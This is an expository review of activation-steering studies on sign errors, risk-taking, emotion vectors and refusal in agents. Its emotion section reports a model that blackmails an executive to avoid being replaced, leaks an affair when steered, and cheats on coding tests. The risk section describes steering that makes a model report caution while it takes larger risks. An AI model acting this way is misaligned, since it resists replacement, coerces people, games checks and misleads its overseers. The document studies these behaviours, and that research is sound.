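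In a long calculation, a language model sometimes writes one wrong plus or minus sign and does everything else correctly. Qwen 2.5 72B gave the determinant of a matrix as 323 instead of 83 because it wrote a minus sign instead of a plus. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) used determinant and integration-by-parts problems to look for the layers responsible for these errors in five models with 14 to 72 billion parameters. They collected 3,253 solutions, some correct and some with a sign error. They used 1,000 to choose the layers and the steering direction, and kept the rest for testing.

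They replayed each solution up to the sign and applied the logit lens at every layer to measure how far the sign the model had written led the other sign. In 70–100% of the clear errors, depending on the model and task, this lead peaked in the last quarter of the network.

They then subtracted a "minus" direction at a few of these late layers and checked whether wrongly written minus signs became plus signs. On the held-out errors, the success rate ranged from 4% to 93%. The highest rate comes from only 14 errors in Llama 3.3 70B, 13 of which flipped, so its 95% interval runs from about 66% to nearly 100%. Random directions of the same size flipped only one sign in 923 attempts, so the effect was specific to the direction. Phi-4 had the largest share of late peaks, 97% for determinants and 100% for integration, but subtracting the direction flipped only about 4% of its errors in either task.

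Knowing that a decision happens late is therefore not enough to change it. But the measure of location recorded only whether the peak fell in the last quarter of the network, and in Phi-4 the sign builds up over about 15 of the 40 layers. A measure of how few layers build up the sign would not have ranked Phi-4 first.

The effect also depends on the dose. All five models received the same nominal doses, but Phi-4's outputs favored the wrong sign on determinants by a median of 17.8 logits, several times the margin in other models. When Agarwal and colleagues adjusted the dose to each case, about half of Phi-4's errors flipped. So Phi-4 can be steered, though less easily than the other models.

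#### Whether the unsteered models depend on those layers

Agarwal and colleagues also removed the contributions of five late layers together, without steering. In Llama, this cut the wrong sign's lead by 4.25 logits on determinants and 7.09 on integration, more than removing any of 40 random sets of five layers did. In Mistral Small 24B, it had almost no effect, although steering at late layers flipped about a third of Mistral's wrong minus signs on determinants and three quarters on integration. So even when steering at some layers changes a model's answers, removing those layers' contributions may not show that the model depends on them. A stronger removal, which also disabled some attention, reduced the lead in all five models, so other components may have compensated for the missing layers in the weaker test.

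#### A "minus" axis, not an "error" axis

Agarwal and colleagues applied the same push to wrong minus signs, wrong plus signs and correct solutions. If they had tested only wrong minus signs, the direction would have looked like a way to correct mistakes. The table gives the share of signs that changed in the determinant task.

| Sign before steering | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.3 70B | Mistral Small 24B |
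|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong minus | 28% | 35% | 34% |
| Right minus | 42% | 95% | 63% |
| Wrong plus | 0% | 43% | 55% |
| Right plus | 0% | 0% | 79% |

In Qwen, the push changed minus signs whether they were right or wrong and left every plus sign alone, so "minus" is a good label for the axis. In Mistral, it changed every kind of sign, which fits neither label. The result in Llama is less clear. Its correct signs fit the "minus" label almost perfectly, but the push also turned 43% of its wrong plus signs into minus signs, which a push away from minus should not do. The same procedure can therefore produce axes that need different labels in different models.

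Agarwal and colleagues fixed their predictions and pass marks before scoring the held-out cases. One prediction was that steering would fail in Phi-4. Of the 29 scored predictions, 23 passed.

### Reported risk and chosen risk

A label like "risk-taking" covers both a model's self-reports and its choices. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested whether steering along one axis changes both. They steered four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters while the models answered two questionnaires and played two games. One questionnaire covers general personality, and the other covers willingness to take risks. In one game the player turns over cards, and in the other the player pumps up a balloon. In both, the reward grows as the player continues, but the player loses it by going too far.

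The researchers built directions from four kinds of material and steered the model by 1σ each way along them. They measured the swing, which is the difference between the outcomes under the two signs, or twice the antisymmetric part. They then divided it by the standard deviation of the swings from eight random directions. An effect passed if its swing was more than 3.5 of these standard deviations above the random average.

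| Material behind the direction | Effects on choices that passed | Median swing in choices | Median swing in self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person | 0 of 24 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Broad personality profiles | 0 of 16 | 0.4 | 8.9 |
| The model's own choices in a game | 16 of 16 | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Instructions to take risks in a game | 11 of 16 | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risk) |

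Directions from descriptions of people changed the model's questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 cases and its choices in none. An experimenter who used only questionnaires would have reported success at steering risk-taking, even though the model's choices hardly changed. Raising the dose to 8σ did not change this. With only eight random directions, no permutation p-value could fall below 1/9, so the threshold depends on a good estimate of how much random effects vary. A median of 42 is so far above the threshold that an imprecise estimate would hardly matter.

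#### Effects that rest on quantity cues

Steering vectors built from instructions seemed to change both kinds of outcome. But one such instruction told the model to "flip as many cards as possible", so the vector might simply push the model towards large numbers. Kocielnik and colleagues computed twelve directions for surface features such as quantities, task wording and answer format, and removed these components from each steering vector before applying it. Vectors built from instructions kept only 32% of their effect on choices (95% interval 18% to 47%), while vectors built from the model's own choices kept 74% (69% to 80%). Most of the loss came from removing the quantity directions.

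This correction, which removes "large number", may also remove some of what the model represents about risk, because taking more risk in both games means choosing a larger number. A game in which the safer option has the larger number would separate risk from number size.

"Risk-taking" is too broad a label even for the directions that changed choices most. A direction built from choices in one game kept only 7% of its effect in the other game, and an axis for a general willingness to take risks should carry over better than that.

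The study also found that removing directions from the model's activations at every layer during steering weakened many of the effects. This shows which directions the effects depend on once the model is steered, but it doesn't test whether the unsteered model uses those directions when it makes a choice.

#### Moving words and choices in opposite directions

The directions for self-report and for choices were close to perpendicular, so Kocielnik and colleagues could combine them. They mixed a choice direction B with a self-report direction S:

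v = normalise((1 − β)B + sβS)

where β is the weight on self-report and s is +1 or −1. With s = +1, both outcomes moved the same way in 91% of cases. With s = −1, reported and chosen risk moved in opposite directions in 69–89% of cases, depending on the model. A model steered like this can describe itself as more cautious while it takes larger risks. Kocielnik and colleagues measured choices from the probabilities of single answers, so they did not establish how far this would go over a long task.

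### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Labels that name feelings need even more care. For *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), a study at the AI company Anthropic, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues built vectors for 171 emotion words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 1,200 short stories for each word about a character experiencing that emotion. The researchers averaged the activations over each story from its 50th token onward, then over all the stories for that emotion, and subtracted the average across emotions. To reduce unrelated influences, they also removed from the vectors the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral text.

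One test of whether the vectors tracked meaning or vocabulary involved changing only a number in the prompt. In one prompt, a user reports taking a dose of the painkiller Tylenol. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the projection on the "afraid" vector increased, although the prompt gained no emotional words. This supports the idea that the label describes what the vector tracks in text.

#### Effects on preferences

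The preference test used 64 activities, from formatting data to helping someone commit fraud. The model chose one activity from every possible pair, with each pair shown in both orders, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Without steering, the model preferred activities that activated the "blissful" vector (correlation 0.71) and avoided those that activated "hostile" (−0.74).

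They then steered the model only while it read half of the activities. At each of several middle layers, they added a vector half as long as the average activation (a norm fraction of 0.5). The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities by an average of 212 Elo points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, these shifts would change an activity's win rate against a previously equal rival from 50% to about 77% and 15%, respectively.

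Both results come from adding a vector, so they compare two axes rather than testing both signs of one. Pushes of equal strength had opposite effects, which general damage to the model does not explain. Across 35 emotion vectors, the size of the steering effect also closely tracked each vector's original correlation with preference (r = 0.85). However, the vectors differ mostly in how pleasant the emotion is. This relationship could reflect that one dimension, so it is weaker evidence that each vector represents the specific emotion it is named after.

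#### Effects on blackmail

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the study, describes a test in which the model manages email at a fictional company. It learns that another system will replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs, while the released version rarely does. Adding the "desperate" direction to the model's activations raised the blackmail rate, and adding "calm" lowered it. Subtracting "calm" produced some of the most extreme answers.

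Other vectors show how much a result depends on which outcome the experimenter measures. Moderate steering along the "anger" vector increased blackmail, but stronger steering led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which left it nothing to threaten with. The blackmail rate would fall at that point, even though the model's behaviour was no safer.

In programming tasks that could be passed only by cheating, adding the "calm" direction reduced cheating and subtracting it increased cheating, often with outbursts in capital letters. Adding the "desperate" direction increased cheating about as much, but the model's reasoning sometimes read as calm and methodical, so judging the text by its tone would have missed the effect in those cases.

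#### What the authors do not infer

Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions", meaning that they influence behaviour somewhat as emotions influence people. They state that the patterns do not imply any subjective experience and may work quite differently from human emotions. They found that the vectors follow whichever emotion matters to the current text, including that of a character in a story, and they did not find a lasting emotional state of the assistant in the activations. Evidence for all four claims about the "desperate" axis would show that the model represents desperation and acts on it, but not that it feels desperate.

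### New prompts for an old axis

An effect with a sound interpretation may still disappear when the prompt changes. Tan and colleagues ran the earliest large test of this in their 2024 study, where steerability slopes varied widely between questions. They also measured the effect of inserting an instruction that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour.

The steerability slopes before and after this change had a rank correlation across data sets of 0.891 in Llama 2 7B Chat and 0.694 in Qwen1.5 14B Chat, so behaviours that were easy to steer tended to remain so. The slopes were lower on average with the new prompts, particularly in Qwen. A high rank correlation doesn't rule out such a drop, because it would still be 1 if every slope halved.

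Tan and colleagues measured the loss by dividing the slope of the transferred vector by the slope of a vector built in the new setting. Transfer tended to be better when the unsteered model behaved similarly in the two settings, but the relationship was weak (correlations of −0.26 and −0.46 with the difference in behaviour). This is inconvenient because people often want to steer a model toward something it does not normally do.

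How easily a behaviour could be steered depended more on the data set than on the model. Behaviours that were easy to steer in one model tended to be easy to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.769 under the original prompts and 0.586 under the changed ones. Only two models were compared, so this may not hold for other pairs.

### Sensitivity and maximum effect

A slope or a single comparison can show that an effect is weaker in a new setting, but it can't show whether the model has become less sensitive to steering or the maximum effect has fallen. Stronger steering can restore the original effect only in the first case.

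In a constructed example, the effect of a push α in a chat setting is

E(α) = M / (1 + (m/α)²)

where M is the maximum effect and m is the midpoint, the dose that produces half of it. In chat, M is 80 points and m is 10. One new setting doubles the midpoint to 20. Another leaves the midpoint at 10 but cuts the maximum to 32 points.

| Dose | Chat | Less sensitive | Lower maximum | Ratio to chat, less sensitive | Ratio to chat, lower maximum |
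|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.0 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 40.0 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 75.3 | 64.0 | 30.1 | 0.85 | 0.40 |

At a dose of 10, both new settings give an effect of 16 points, which is 0.4 times the effect in chat. A single measurement cannot determine two unknowns. At a dose of 40, one setting shows most of the effect seen in chat, while the other still shows only 0.4 times as much. Telling the settings apart requires measuring the effect at several doses in each, including some high enough to show where the curve levels off.

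### From chat to agents

Developers usually choose a steering dose in chat, but many models now work as agents, which plan, call tools and read the results over several turns. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, measured full dose-response curves in both settings. The experiments used six models and steering that either raised or lowered how often a model refuses requests. Pinto tested each of the eight combinations of model and direction on about 200 requests, once in chat and once inside an agent prompt with dummy tools.

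Pinto fitted an S-shaped curve in each setting and calculated the shift as the agent midpoint minus the chat midpoint. A negative shift means that the agent needs a smaller dose. Dose units differ between models, so only the ratio of the midpoints is comparable across rows.

| Model | Effect on refusal | Chat midpoint | Agent midpoint | Shift (95% interval) | Agent / chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
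| Llama 3.1 8B | Raise | 4.84 | 5.85 | +1.01 (0.78 to 1.27) | 1.21 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Lower | 17.9 | 12.4 | −5.5 (−7.9 to −3.2) | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Lower | 17.0 | 6.2 | −10.9 (−15.8 to −4.6) | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Raise | 33.0 | 20.6 | −12.4 (−13.7 to −10.9) | 0.63 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Raise | 2,320 | 1,434 | −886 (−945 to −806) | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Raise | 17.8 | 17.5 | −0.2 (−1.3 to 0.8) | 0.99 |

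Three models needed a smaller push as agents than in chat, one needed a larger push, and one showed no clear change. A push that has a moderate effect in chat could therefore be too strong in an agent built on Qwen2.5 7B and too weak in one built on Llama.

The evidence for shifts in both directions is weaker than it looks in the table, because only Llama shows a positive shift. When Pinto excluded high doses, following a stricter rule in two of the study's plans, Llama's interval became −0.03 to 1.59, which includes zero. The criteria for admitting a result also made positive shifts harder to observe, so the study cannot show how common they are.

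#### The ratio of effects at one dose

Pinto's earlier work divided the effect in the agent by the effect in chat at one dose and treated the result as a property of the model. Across the full dose curves, this ratio ranged from 0.07 to 1.11 in Llama and from 0.84 to 10.05 when raising refusal in Qwen2.5 7B. In all five combinations in this analysis, the ratio was above 1 at some doses and below 1 at others, so the same model would count as easier or harder to steer as an agent depending on the dose.

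At high doses, the ratio can also be close to 1 even when the midpoint has shifted. It was 1.00 for Llama at a dose of 9 and 1.04 for Qwen2.5 7B at a dose of 53, with overlapping intervals, although their midpoints had moved in opposite directions. This is expected because both doses are well above the midpoints, where the curves have nearly levelled off.

A change in sensitivity alone, as in the constructed example, would keep the ratio on one side of 1, so Pinto's curves must also differ in some other way. A sideways shift fitted the data better than a change in height in all five combinations, or in four of the five without the highest doses. But in three combinations, the size of the shift depended on whether Pinto measured it at a quarter or three quarters of the full response. The midpoint is a better summary than a ratio at one dose, but it describes only one point on each curve.

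#### Why equal plateaus do not mean equal effects

The upper plateaus in the two settings agreed to within 0.013, but Pinto does not conclude from this that the maximum effects were the same. When a push lowers refusal, its plateau is zero refusals, whatever the starting rate. If a push takes refusals from 90% to zero in chat and from 60% to zero in an agent, the plateaus are identical but the maximum effects are 90 and 60 percentage points. The midpoint can therefore be well measured even though the comparison of maximum effects remains unsettled.

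#### The excluded results

Pinto excluded two combinations because, in each, at least one midpoint was above the highest dose at which the steering direction could still be distinguished from random directions. One, in Starling 7B, showed no clear shift. The other, raising refusal in OLMo 2 7B, would have been the second positive shift, and it was very large.

In one case, the agent's response rose to 0.995 at a dose of 30, then fell to about zero at 43, where only 2 of 200 agent answers were coherent. The curve fit included this collapse as part of the response, which placed the agent midpoint at 37, between the two doses, and gave a shift of +20.4. Using the dose at which the observed response first reached halfway gave a shift of −3.6. The sign depended on the method, so neither figure is a usable estimate. Plotting the share of coherent answers beside the curve makes this kind of error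 easy to see.

#### What might cause the shift

Activations in the agent prompt were 0.86 to 0.91 times as long as in chat, so the same push was a larger fraction of their length. That difference alone would make midpoints 9–14% lower in the agent prompt than in chat, but they were 31–64% lower in the OLMo and Qwen2.5 7B experiments and higher in Llama. Stating the dose as a fraction of the activation's length would therefore not have removed the shift.

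Besides the difference in agent format, only the chat prompt contained an instruction encouraging compliance, which could itself affect refusal. Pinto planned an experiment that would edit the agent format while keeping the task the same, but did not run it. An automated AI system designed and ran much of the study under Pinto's direction, and an audit found that one planned check against random directions had never run. Applying that check afterwards would not have removed any of the clear shifts, but an independent replication would be useful.

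#### The failed forecast

If developers could predict the shift, they would not need to measure both curves. The predictors of steerability described earlier, such as d′, are properties of the axis and the examples behind it, so they stay the same when the setting changes and cannot explain a shift within one model. Pinto instead forecast the shift from the model's activations in both settings. The forecast ranked the shifts perfectly in the first four models and again in five. With four models, a perfect ranking in either direction happens by chance one time in twelve.

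Before testing Gemma 3 12B, Pinto recorded a prediction that its shift would be positive and, after rescaling, the largest of the six. The measured shift was clearly negative, at −886, and the agent needed only 62% of the chat dose. The formula had predicted +56 from an input thousands of times outside the range used to fit it. For now, finding the right dose in a new setting requires measuring the curve there. Pinto's rule is that a usable curve needs at least five doses in each setting, covering at least a fourfold range that includes the midpoint. Only one of 25 pairs of dose ranges in the earlier study's data met that rule.
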